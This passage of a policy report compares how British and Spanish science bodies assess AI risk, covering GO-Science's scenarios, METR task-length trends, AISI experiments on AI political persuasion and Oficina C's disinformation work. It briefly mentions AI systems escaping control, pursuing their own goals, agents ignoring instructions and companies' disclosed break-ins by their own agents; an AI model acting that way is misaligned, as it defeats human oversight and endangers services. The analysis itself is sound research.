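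The rule is also difficult to apply consistently. In Augmented Growth, AI transforms public services, including healthcare, and the Five Eyes countries agree on safety standards with the EU. Britain runs many of those services and belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so its government must have done something. Other governments are free to act throughout the scenarios. The United States forms a partnership with its leading AI companies in Take-Off and China nationalises its AI industry, while Britain does little. An official reading the scenarios could think Britain has even less influence than it does.

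GO-Science recommends two other exercises that give the government a more active part. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it, separating what Britain controls from what it can only influence. In the second exercise, they test a plan against sudden shocks. In one of GO-Science's examples, safety checks agreed by governments and laboratories fail because nobody could test a very general system in every use. For the hospital plan, officials would ask what to do if the supplier's model had passed all its tests but turned out to be unsafe.

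The only one of the five scenarios with a capability score of 5 also has the lowest possible score for security, so departments cannot use the set to study a future in which AI advances very quickly and remains under control. Such a future could still cause severe unemployment or concentrate power in a few companies. GO-Science acknowledges that the set also omits the possibility that highly capable AI might spread slowly because of its cost, the law or public distrust. It also warns that shortages of energy and computing power could hold AI back in many futures, and that the scenarios contain relatively little about effects on society such as loneliness.

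### Evidence that dates quickly

GO-Science wrote the first set of scenarios in 2023, dated the report January 2024 and published it in April 2025, about 17 months after the summit it was meant to inform. By then its descriptions of the latest models were badly out of date, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful open-weight model that changed expectations about who could compete. The report may have helped officials while it was confidential, but outside experts could not correct it until they had seen it.

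The first set's most cautious scenario also became outdated within three years. In AI Disappoints, systems in 2030 still struggle with complex reasoning and other multi-step tasks. By 2026, according to GO-Science, leading systems could already work through more complex problems of this kind. GO-Science replaced the scenario with Slow Burn because it now considered AI unlikely to disappoint so completely. Slow Burn could also underestimate AI, so officials should be careful about treating it as the least that AI will do.

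The 2026 report came out sooner after its research, but some of its figures were already old. To show how fast AI is improving, GO-Science cites METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete about half the time. A task's length is the time it would take a skilled person. GO-Science gives the figures as about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. But in May, a month before the report appeared, METR had added a newer model to its chart. METR put that model at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

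The rate of improvement matters more for the scenarios than any single score. GO-Science reports that the length of these tasks doubles about every seven months, a figure that comes from 2025 research and describes an earlier, slower trend. GO-Science's own figures imply a doubling roughly every three months, since going from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months is a 180-fold increase, or about seven and a half doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a similar figure of 89 days for the period since 2024, though METR later lowered some recent scores by up to 20 per cent. AISI, one of GO-Science's partners on the report, estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a stricter measure that requires success 80 per cent of the time.

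The doubling rate affects when the middle scenarios might arrive. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or more. A working month is about 160 hours, just under four doublings from 12 hours. AI would reach that point in spring 2028 if task length doubles every seven months, or in spring 2027 if it doubles every four. A department that expects to have until 2029 or 2030 may therefore have less time.

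This calculation does not show that either scenario will come true early. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where a computer can often check the answer, and much professional work is less tidy. Most employers also need AI to succeed more than half the time. GO-Science makes both points and says that it did not base its scenarios on any one benchmark. It described outcomes in 2030 instead of individual models so that the scenarios would remain useful when newer models appeared. That is sensible, but officials still need current evidence to judge whether progress is slowing, continuing or accelerating. GO-Science could update a short page of such figures every few months without rewriting the scenarios.

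### How departments have used the scenarios

GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the scenarios and that demand for them is regular. In the example it describes in detail, the Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the 2026 scenarios to examine its own plans. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) explains how officials are supposed to use the new set, but gives no examples of a policy that changed.

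The health department changed the framework considerably. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and focused on whether Britain's health and care system could use it well. It took access to mean having the infrastructure to run AI on a large scale, and treated global cooperation partly as a choice between building AI in Britain and buying it from abroad. It then extended each scenario further into the future and compared the effects on patients, staff, equity, and health and care services. To check the results, it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, AI industry specialists and others, looked for common themes in the transcripts, and revised the scenarios.

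The department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the three scenarios with the most capable AI. This implied a judgement about likelihood, which GO-Science had avoided making, and recent progress gives that judgement some support. But the choice left out Open Frontier, in which criminals have wide access to less advanced AI and attackers outpace defenders. Omitting it may be reasonable in a review of how the health service might use AI, but would remove one of the most important tests of a plan to defend hospitals against cyberattacks.

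GO-Science explains how the health department carried out this work but does not identify any decision that resulted from it, so it is unclear whether the exercise improved the department's plans. Departments could show the effect of a stress test by publishing, where security allows, what they had planned before it and what they changed afterwards.

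## Britain: misinformation and what the public is told about AI risk

British public bodies have good experimental evidence on how well AI can change people's opinions. They know much less about whether it has affected an election, or how many people see the false claims it helps to produce. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) summarises such evidence for legislators, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has helped run some of the largest experiments. GO-Science wrote its scenarios for officials, but has also asked a small group of people what they think of them.

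### What Parliament gets from POST

POST gives both Houses of Parliament short, impartial briefings on science. Its advisers, often working with doctoral students on placement, read the published research and interview academics, officials, companies and charities. Outside reviewers check the drafts. The briefings set out evidence and policy options without recommending any.

POST's *Disinformation* (2024) acknowledges that disinformation can be hard to distinguish from misinformation in practice. It reports that the British government and the United Nations, among others, consider disinformation a high risk because it could promote social unrest and undermine elections. This is a judgement about possible harm, not a measurement of harm already done.

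Studies of how much disinformation people see are less alarming, but researchers disagree about what they mean. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, explains that most of these studies find very little in circulation, and that some researchers therefore think the public worries too much. But the studies usually count links to websites known for publishing falsehoods, so they miss false claims typed directly into posts. Newspapers and broadcasters can also bring a false story to many people who would never have seen the original.

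MPs also have to judge such claims in their own work. In July 2024, less than two weeks after a general election, the House of Commons Library published *Disinformation and its effects on society* (Lally, 2024), a quick guide for the new Parliament. It describes assessing information as a key part of an MP's role.

### What 32 people made of the scenarios

The Government Office for Science added an exercise with the public to its first set of AI scenarios. It commissioned the research company Thinks, which recruited 32 people in three places, with a mix of backgrounds and opinions about AI. Each person attended one workshop in person and one online.

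At the first workshop, participants discussed how much weight Britain should give to the safety of AI, its capability, how widely people use it, and constraints such as regulation. They then looked at summaries of the five scenarios, discussed how plausible each one was, and returned to their priorities. At the second workshop, they reviewed the researchers' analysis of their comments and discussed what governments, companies and individuals should do.

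The participants agreed that safety mattered most. They wanted AI to be capable enough to be useful, but with safety measures in place before its abilities improved. This result is less informative than it sounds, because Thinks had described a safer system as one that is reliable, well understood and appropriately used, which few people would object to. One participant thought AI's biggest benefit would be in medicine, so a harder question would have been how long to delay a new treatment for more testing.

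They worried most about crime and economic disruption. They considered job losses inevitable, expected older people to suffer most, and wanted the government to stop companies from making staff redundant and to fund retraining through taxes. Some were frightened by the scenario in which a company releases a system too general to test fully. One said that a system able to outsmart people and get past security was "not a risk worth taking".

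The group liked the AI Disappoints scenario best because it avoided most of the dangers in the other four. One participant described it as a future in which "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Some were content to see money wasted on disappointing technology if that kept them safe. GO-Science has since dropped this scenario from the set that officials use.

All five scenarios in the exercise were unfavourable by design, which probably made the risks easier to discuss than the benefits. But the facilitators kept reminding participants of this, and participants had expressed more concern than excitement even before they saw the scenarios. GO-Science acknowledges that it worked faster and on a smaller scale than it would have liked, and the experts it consulted wanted a much larger public dialogue.

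Workshops with thirty-two people can show why participants hold a view and what they would give up for more safety, but not how common those views are. The government can measure that with the Public Attitudes to Data and AI tracker, a repeated survey of several thousand adults that can also show whether concern is rising. GO-Science would need both the workshops and the survey to know whether the public supports a particular policy.

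### How AI persuades people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. The researchers, from AISI and several universities, published the study in *Science* in December 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale of 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to move them towards a particular position, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. The researchers then compared the participants' opinions with those of a control group who had no such conversation.

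Models were most persuasive when researchers told them to focus on facts and evidence. These models moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques borrowed from psychology, appealing to a person's moral values and drawing out people's own experiences as canvassers do, were less effective than simply telling the model to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

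How a developer trains a model after its basic training also had a large effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add only 3.2 points. They also built a scoring system that predicted which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. It raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly as much as the older version of GPT-4o. A government that watched only the largest developers could therefore miss a campaign that made a small model more persuasive.

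The researchers used another AI model to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the instructions for the newer version of GPT-4o emphasised information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when they did not. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

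This tendency had exceptions. Among models the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one that was not. The errors therefore look more like a by-product of packing many claims into a conversation than the reason people changed their minds, so a developer may be able to reduce them without making the model less convincing. But fact-checking would not remove the worry about influence, because a model can persuade people with true statements chosen to favour one side.

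### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI models. The team again included AISI researchers, and AISI funded the work. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI model. The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. The table shows how much each group of persuaders influenced people, compared with a neutral chat on another topic.

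| Persuaders | Experience and preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | The best of 1,154 people in a four-round contest | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least a semi-final in a major international competition, and eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
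| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further eight hours with a tool that showed what AI would have said | 9.7 |
| AI, without limits | Instructions to provide information | About 13 to 14 |
| AI, limited to human speed and length | The same instructions | About 10 |

The debaters helped choose the issues and could win up to £1,000, but AI still beat them. Coaching narrowed the gap, although the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

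The last row of the table probably explains most of AI's lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a typical conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

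The chat system made this advantage larger than it might be elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in answers prepared in advance, which would help with what the debaters lacked but might make the campaigner sound less attentive.

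Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. Advice to be sceptical of chatbots may therefore do little good unless people also have an easy way to check what they read.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had previously raised funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. AI can therefore change what people do as well as what they tell a researcher, at least when very little is at stake.

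### Elections and ordinary life

Neither AISI study measured how people voted. The participants were volunteers on a paid survey website who had agreed to a conversation that most voters would avoid or abandon. They heard from one side at a time, whereas in an election a rival can answer, perhaps using the same AI model. The human persuaders were strangers, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts.

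Much of the effect also wore off. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When 2,782 of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants rated the policy questions again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

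The effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters have these conversations. If one voter in a hundred had a conversation as effective as these, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points immediately and 0.02 points several months later. A shift that small would rarely decide an election, but a campaign could concentrate its conversations in the final week and in a few marginal seats. People who talk to a chatbot every day might also be persuaded repeatedly, and nobody has yet tested whether such effects add up.

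*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a related American experiment, published in Nature, in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. The change was in how people rated the candidates in a survey, so some of them may have felt slightly warmer towards Harris and still voted for Trump.

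Campaigns and covert influence operations have reportedly begun to use AI to hold text conversations with voters. To estimate the effect on an election, researchers would need to know how many people reply, how long they continue, and what they would have read or heard otherwise. The last of these matters because a chatbot that replaces a misleading leaflet could leave a voter better informed. Campaigns and technology companies hold most of this information, so AISI could not obtain it just by running a larger survey.

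### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think that warnings about human extinction are harmful because they draw attention away from biased software, fraud and fake images. They also suspect that the warnings suit technology companies, which may prefer a debate about hypothetical future machines to one about their current products. In 2023 a Nature editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

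*Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people judge risk in public, replies to that editorial. It argues that the more disastrous a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to examine an unlikely catastrophe, but it doesn't settle how much of a limited budget to spend on it or whether hearing about one risk makes people care less about another.

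Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that question in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated the risks.

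The headlines about catastrophe strengthened people's belief that AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause such harms. Whichever headlines they read, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

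There was one exception in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the expected impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look important by chance. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They found no significant effect on the same measure in a third experiment with 4,800 new participants.

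The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its evidence, since failing to find a consistent effect does not prove that there is none. Hoes was more careful in telling the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The experiments also do not test part of the critics' complaint. People can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but ministers' time, front-page space and research budgets are limited. Having participants read five headlines once cannot show how years of coverage would affect any of the three. A better test would track how much parliamentary time, official staff and research money went to each kind of risk before and after warnings of catastrophe became common.

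Campaigners have a different reason to talk about present harms. In a November preprint, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and his colleagues argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect such a distant danger with their own lives (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025). They say concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. The GO-Science workshops fit this pattern, since participants who had discussed an uncontrollable AI system still worried most about crime and work.

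A campaign wants people to act, so it has reason to use the message that moves them most. A science office shouldn't choose its subjects this way, or it would say less about loss of control simply because the subject is hard to imagine, whatever the evidence. It can still learn from campaigners how to explain a remote risk, for example by describing what would happen in a particular hospital.

### Explaining a risk when the evidence is uncertain

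An office can start by separating its findings from its recommendations. In its chapter on the workshops, GO-Science separates "What the participants said" from a "Key message for policymakers". Readers can see that participants demanded safety, while GO-Science suggested that departments publicise successful uses of AI. That suggestion deserves some caution, because participants doubted that the benefits would arrive, and a department that advertised its successes without its failures would be asking for trust it had not earned.

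It also helps to say how sure the researchers are. AI's remaining effect after several months was 1.9 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. An office could tell the public that the effect was probably small but unlikely to be zero, which is more useful than saying that AI "can change minds for months". Where nobody can calculate an interval, an office can report disagreement, as GO-Science did for its scenario about a system too general to test. It noted that some experts thought a catastrophe by 2030 implausible, while others thought the scenario worth planning for. GO-Science could have improved this by saying how many experts held each view and why.

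A good assessment also includes the findings that would change it. Hackenburg and colleagues list several open questions, including whether repeated conversations make the effects last, whether people do better against AI face to face, and how often AI replaces other sources of persuasion. An office writing about elections could, for example, commit to raising its estimate of the danger if repeated conversations had a cumulative effect, and to lowering it if most voters stopped replying after one message. Readers could then tell whether a later change of view came from new evidence or from political pressure.

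Two research teams offer useful examples of correcting mistakes in public. After their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that asking what AI was "capable" of might mix up how likely a harm was with how serious it would be. They explained the problem and ran the study again with separate questions about likelihood and severity. The 2026 persuasion paper was also revised after its first release in June. Its original title claimed that AI systems out-persuade expert humans, and the revised title adds that they do so in text-based dialogue. The revision also includes the follow-up survey, which makes the findings look less dramatic.

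The persuasion team published its data, its code and 24 example conversations, but AISI's rules prevent it from sharing the rest of the transcripts. Many contain personal information, and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. These are good reasons, but without the transcripts, other researchers cannot recheck most of the claims that the team's software rated as true or false. AISI could let a few independent researchers examine the transcripts on its premises and publish what they find.

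Parliamentary briefings also need correcting, even if they were accurate when published. POST's note on disinformation came out before either of the AISI persuasion studies. An adviser would need only a few hours to add a dated paragraph to the top of an older briefing, listing the main evidence that has appeared since. This could stop an MP from relying on an outdated account in a debate.

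## Spain: the parliamentary science office, AI and disinformation

Oficina C, the science office of Spain's Congress of Deputies, has reported on AI in health, AI in education and the use of AI to spread disinformation. None of the 14 reports it published up to the end of 2024 is mainly about loss of control or catastrophic misuse of AI. A Spanish long-term safety organisation covered both in 2023, but wrote mainly about how to apply the European Union's planned AI law. The way Congress chooses topics probably explains much of the gap in Oficina C's work.

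### How a topic becomes a report

Two coordinators run Oficina C, one from Congress and one from FECYT, the public science foundation. The office's budget comes from a 2021 agreement between the two institutions. They increased the sum in 2024, according to the office's annual report for that year, *Memoria de actividades de la Oficina de Ciencia y Tecnología del Congreso*. The report gives a total of 14 publications since the office began, so the website's total of 17 probably includes later ones.

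The staff draw up a shortlist of subjects with an advisory committee of 12 institutions, including the national research council, the conference of university rectors and the Carlos III health institute. The Bureau, the governing body of Congress, then picks the topics for the year. Oficina C's *Método C*, a diagram of the procedure, appears to give five criteria: a limited scope, scientific evidence, relevance to Congress, importance in the medium to long term, and the capacity to encourage debate.

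Politicians therefore choose the subjects, and the staff and their experts decide what the reports say about them. Deputies may be more willing to use a report that their own Bureau requested. But the office cannot use a full report to warn them about a danger unless the Bureau has chosen that subject.

One staff member leads each report, and a coordinator supervises. The library of the Congress of Deputies collects earlier parliamentary work on the subject, and the staff read the research and interview specialists for about an hour each. The specialists then review the draft, and the office credits them by name. For the report on disinformation, the staff consulted 18 experts, cited 492 documents and held two rounds of review.

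Experts who review their own contributions will notice if the office has misunderstood them, but they are less likely to notice what everyone left out. In 2024 the office tried a different kind of review, in which six experts spent three hours discussing its draft report on preventing suicide, so they could challenge one another as well as the text. Researchers can also volunteer through the office's website, as 82 did in 2024. Two of that year's contributors had come to the office this way.

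### What happened to 330 public proposals

In October 2024 the office asked the public for topics for the first time. Anyone could fill in an online form from 14 October to 3 November. The summary of Oficina C's annual report gives the number of proposals as 330, while the main text gives 336, from 307 internet addresses.

The staff filtered the proposals and used them, along with suggestions from the advisory committee, to prepare a list of 20 topics for the Bureau. Fourteen topics came wholly or partly from the public and 14 wholly or partly from the committee, so at least eight of the public's 14 also drew on the committee's suggestions.

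The people who replied were also far from typical. More than 91 per cent had been to university, over a third had a doctorate, and about 40 per cent worked in universities or research. "Health" and "pollution" were among the most common words in their proposals. The office concluded that most participants probably were, or had been, part of the scientific community, and said it would try to reach other people next time.

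The annual report does not name the 20 topics, so readers cannot tell whether the risk of losing control of AI was among them and the Bureau turned it down. If the Bureau published the full list each year, with a sentence on why it chose some topics over others, readers could see whether a neglected risk was never listed or was listed but not chosen.

### Closed-door meetings and their results

After publishing its reports, the office invites deputies to meet some of the experts in private. At these meetings, called "Dialogues C", staff summarise the report and deputies then question the experts. Meeting in private makes it easier for deputies to admit that they don't understand something, but it also prevents the public from hearing any answers that go beyond the report.

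According to Oficina C, 25 experts met 46 deputies and advisers in February 2024 to discuss six reports, including the one on disinformation. The 39 who filled in a questionnaire gave the meetings an average mark of 9.3 out of 10, though people who choose to attend are likely to approve. In November, only 18 deputies and advisers came to the four meetings on that year's reports. Congress had lengthened its sittings that week to make up for those it cancelled after the floods in Valencia. One of the four meetings was about AI and education, and three deputies also attended a demonstration of software for teaching machine learning in schools.

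The clearest evidence of influence comes from a report on ageing. The conservative People's Party cited it in a motion on older people's difficulties with digital technology, and the Socialists cited it in a motion for a national strategy against loneliness. A committee debated both motions, and the Socialists' passed in March 2024, though such motions are not laws. Rival parties could use the same evidence because neither had commissioned it alone.

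The effect of other reports is harder to trace. Seven experts who had contributed to the report on suicide later helped the health ministry write its national plan. The plan includes some of the report's main ideas but has no references, so nobody can tell whether those ideas came from the report or from the experts' earlier work. In a survey on Oficina C's web page *Method C*, 96 per cent of the 181 experts who replied approved of the working method, but only 49 per cent expected the reports to have an important effect on policy.

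The office can also return to an old report when Congress needs it. While deputies were considering a law on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, the office organised a meeting on its earlier report about neurodegenerative diseases. Sixteen deputies questioned four experts for an hour and a half on issues in the bill. The same arrangement could work for a bill on AI if the office had already written a relevant report.

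The scheme that pairs researchers with deputies has a more limited purpose. Oficina C's *Programa de emparejamiento ciencia-congreso de los diputados* (2026), a guide for applicants, says that the scheme is not meant to give deputies scientific advice and that applicants need not work on the subject of a current report. In 2024 the office chose ten researchers from 222 applicants to follow their partners for three days. It also held a workshop where they looked for subjects worth a future report, which gives an AI researcher another way to suggest one.

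### What the office told deputies about disinformation

Oficina C released *Disinformation in the digital age* (2023) in January 2024. It distinguishes misinformation, disinformation and malinformation much as the 2022 American research roadmap did, and counts falsehoods spread for profit as disinformation. In ordinary Spanish, however, *desinformación* covers both honest mistakes and deliberate lies. The staff also point out that the original author's intent is usually unknown, and that people who believe a lie often spread it.

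Disinformation campaigns often mix true and false material and adapt one broad story to whatever is in the news. They can succeed without making anyone believe a false statement, because their aim may only be to make people doubt an election result or stop trusting official sources. This makes success hard to measure, since a survey of how many people believe a particular lie will not detect a general loss of trust.

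The causes of disinformation are just as difficult to separate. Economic crises and inequality have weakened trust in institutions, while newspapers have lost money and staff. Social media companies sell advertising by holding people's attention, and sensational falsehoods hold attention well. Repetition makes a claim feel familiar and therefore more believable. Several of these conditions could also be effects of disinformation.

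Oficina C reports that echo chambers, in which people meet only opinions like their own, are rarer than researchers once assumed and mostly attract people whose views are already extreme. Some studies find that real people with verified accounts do more to spread falsehoods than automated accounts do. A false story also reaches many more people once politicians, newspapers or television repeat it.

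The office is less consistent about harm. The summary calls the effects of disinformation "a clear threat for democratic systems" and treats the problem as a national security matter. Much later, the staff write that there is "very limited solid evidence" that disinformation changes how people think and act offline. Most causal evidence covers short-term effects on individuals, such as their emotional reactions or online behaviour. Researchers cannot easily run a controlled experiment on a whole society, and companies withhold much of the data that might help.

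Both statements could be true, since a threat can be serious before anyone has measured the damage. But a deputy who read only the summary would learn that the subject is complex, and not how weak the evidence of harm is. The staff also report that 53 per cent of people in Spain encounter false information every day, compared with 37 per cent across the EU. Those figures come from a 2018 opinion survey, which measured how often people think they see false information. Some of the difference could reflect Spaniards' greater suspicion of the news.

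The office is most useful on remedies, because it tells deputies what researchers have tested and where the results stop.

| Remedy | What the evidence supports | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a claim after people have seen it | Usually reduces false belief and is better than doing nothing | Some people keep the belief, and fact-checkers cannot cover everything |
| Preparing people in advance | Explaining a false claim or a common trick helps people recognise it later, and teaching games look promising | Preparing a whole population on many subjects is difficult |
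| Media education | Teaching specific warning signs and reminding people about accuracy can help | Few programmes have proper evaluations, and clumsy ones can make people distrust all information |
| Redesigning social media | Small obstacles to forwarding a message can reduce sharing | Companies are unlikely to add them without pressure from governments or the public |
| Detection with AI | Software can help find false content and fake accounts | The tools need more development and raise problems of bias and privacy |

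Regulation is harder to assess. The EU began with a voluntary code for technology companies, strengthened it in 2022 after reviews found it had too little effect, and then gave large platforms legal duties under the Digital Services Act. The experts Oficina C consulted advised against regulating content because they thought governments have no authority to decide what is true and are not always neutral. They preferred rules on how false material spreads and earns money, such as limits on advertising income and more openness about the algorithms that choose what people see.

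The Trump administration had a similar worry about officials judging the truth, but responded by cutting research. The Spanish experts wanted more research, better access to companies' data, and a national strategy, which public bodies and outside specialists had agreed to work on. Spain's intelligence service already monitors those behind disinformation campaigns inside the country, so parliament has good reason to ask who checks that this monitoring does not extend to lawful opinion.

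### AI as a forger and a detector

The 2023 report deals with AI mainly as a way to make and distribute false material. Language models can imitate the style of a trusted source, and deepfakes can show people doing things they never did. The report emphasizes sexual images made without consent, which mostly harm women and can be used for blackmail. It warns that the technology for generating false material was already ahead of the technology for detecting it. It also predicts that AI will help fact-checkers, for instance by connecting a local rumour to an international campaign.

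The warning that machine-written text could take disinformation to "previously unknown levels" was about what the technology might do. The British persuasion experiments have since measured part of that potential. Most of the remedies in the table depend on someone identifying a false or misleading item, so they would do little about a chatbot that persuades people with carefully selected facts. A short update on this point would help deputies more than another warning about deepfakes.

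### Why the most severe risks are missing

The disinformation report does not cover AI systems that escape human control or help people build weapons, and the staff had little reason to include them in a report on that subject. The 2022 report on health and the 2024 report on education each cover the use of AI in one public service. Other subjects in 2023 and 2024 included air quality, forest fires, neuroscience and the raw materials needed for clean energy. These are sensible choices for a parliament, but general-purpose AI has no report of its own.

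The selection criteria are one possible explanation. A report on AI in schools has a clear scope and can draw on research about pupils and teachers. The risks of advanced AI have no obvious boundary, and in 2022 much of the writing on loss of control was theoretical. But the criteria also require medium- to long-term importance, which should have favoured the topic.

The advisory committee may be another reason. Oficina C's *Advisory Committee* lists members representing research centres, universities, learned societies, science parks and public funding bodies. None of these institutions is a long-term safety organisation or mainly studies catastrophic risk, though several employ AI researchers who could raise the subject. The committee also suggests experts for the staff to interview, so a gap in its knowledge could affect a report's contents as well as the choice of topic.

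The argument that there is too little evidence has become much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report*, for which Spain nominated a panel member, now summarises the research, and companies have disclosed break-ins by their own AI agents. The office could also narrow the question to whether Spanish hospitals and power companies could stop an AI agent that ignored its instructions. A report on that question would meet all five criteria without requiring the Bureau to take a position on human extinction.

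### A safety organisation's proposals for Spain

*Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2023) starts from risks that Oficina C has not taken up as a topic. Its publisher, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (also known as the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales), studies global catastrophic risks. The report came out while the EU was still negotiating its AI law and Spain was preparing a regulatory sandbox, a trial of about three years in which companies would test how to comply with the law.

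The report divides the dangers into two groups. In adversarial risks, the harm is linked directly to its cause, which may be a person who misuses AI or an AI system that pursues its own goals against human interests. The report describes the second of these as unprecedented and likely to need new solutions. Either could lead to cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to gain a military or civil advantage, or the manipulation of users. Structural risks come from the use of AI on a very large scale and include mass unemployment, inequality, bias, handing control of vital infrastructure to machines, and difficulty in telling which information is reliable.

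That last risk is close to the subject of Oficina C's report on disinformation. Oficina C examined how false information affects society and treated AI as one of many causes, while Riesgos Catastróficos Globales examined how AI affects society and treated unreliable information as one of eight threats. A deputy deciding whether to fund media education needs the first approach, while deciding which AI models need outside checks requires the second.

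The organisation made nine recommendations:

- identify the most advanced systems by the computing power used to train them;
- require outside audits of those systems and internal assessments of others;
- have specialists attack systems to find weaknesses and possible misuse;
- strengthen companies' management of risk;
- record serious incidents in a database and publish an annual analysis;
- make the original developer legally responsible for a system's integrity after others start to use it;
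- prepare emergency plans to change or withdraw a harmful product;
- bring foundation models, the general models on which companies build other products, under the law;
- develop principles for military AI, which the law would not cover.

Computing power is a practical first test because it is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do. But a computing threshold can miss a smaller model that later adjustments have made more dangerous, such as the persuasive small model in the British experiments. The recommended record of incidents would partly make up for this, because it could reveal harm from systems below the threshold.

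The EU law of 2024 does cover general-purpose models and uses training computation to help identify those that pose the greatest risks. It still excludes systems built solely for military use. The law's overlap with the Spanish proposals does not show that they influenced it, since the European Parliament had already voted to add requirements for generative AI.

The report's most visible link with elected politicians is its foreword, by Ibán García del Blanco, then a Spanish Socialist member of the European Parliament. He praised the report, but wrote about risks that voters would recognise, concerning education, fundamental rights, disinformation and democratic control. He did not mention AI systems that pursue their own goals.

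Nobody from the organisation is among the 18 experts in Oficina C's disinformation report or on the advisory committee. Its staff may have met deputies or answered the public consultation, but those lists would not show this. The organisation could also propose a topic or offer an expert through the office's usual channels. Oficina C would then have to balance the organisation's evidence against that of specialists who doubt the most severe scenarios, as it would with any group that campaigns for a policy.

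### How far Spain is typical

Oficina C belongs to EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment offices. In October 2024 it took part in the network's annual conference in Oslo, where members presented a joint report on AI and democracy to which Oficina C contributed, according to its *News*. Britain's POST published a briefing on disinformation the same year. Oficina C's interest in AI's effects on public debate was therefore ordinary for an office of this kind. Parliaments have direct experience of elections and political argument, which may make these effects an easier subject to agree on than loss of control over AI.

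The joint theme does not show how much attention each office gives to other AI risks in its own work, so Spain's lack of a report on them could be common or unusual. Counting each member's published AI reports and recording which risks they cover would allow a better comparison.

The network could also help fill the gap. In late 2023, at Oficina C's suggestion, staff from the member offices began meeting online every month, with an average attendance of 22. The US Government Accountability Office, which serves Congress, gave a talk on generative AI, and the Norwegian and German offices led a session on using AI in their own work. Oficina C wrote an ethical guide for its staff on the same subject in 2024. If one member prepared a good summary of the evidence on loss of control, the others could translate it and add what their own laws and public services require, which would take much less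 work than starting from nothing.

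## India: the Principal Scientific Adviser and national AI guidelines

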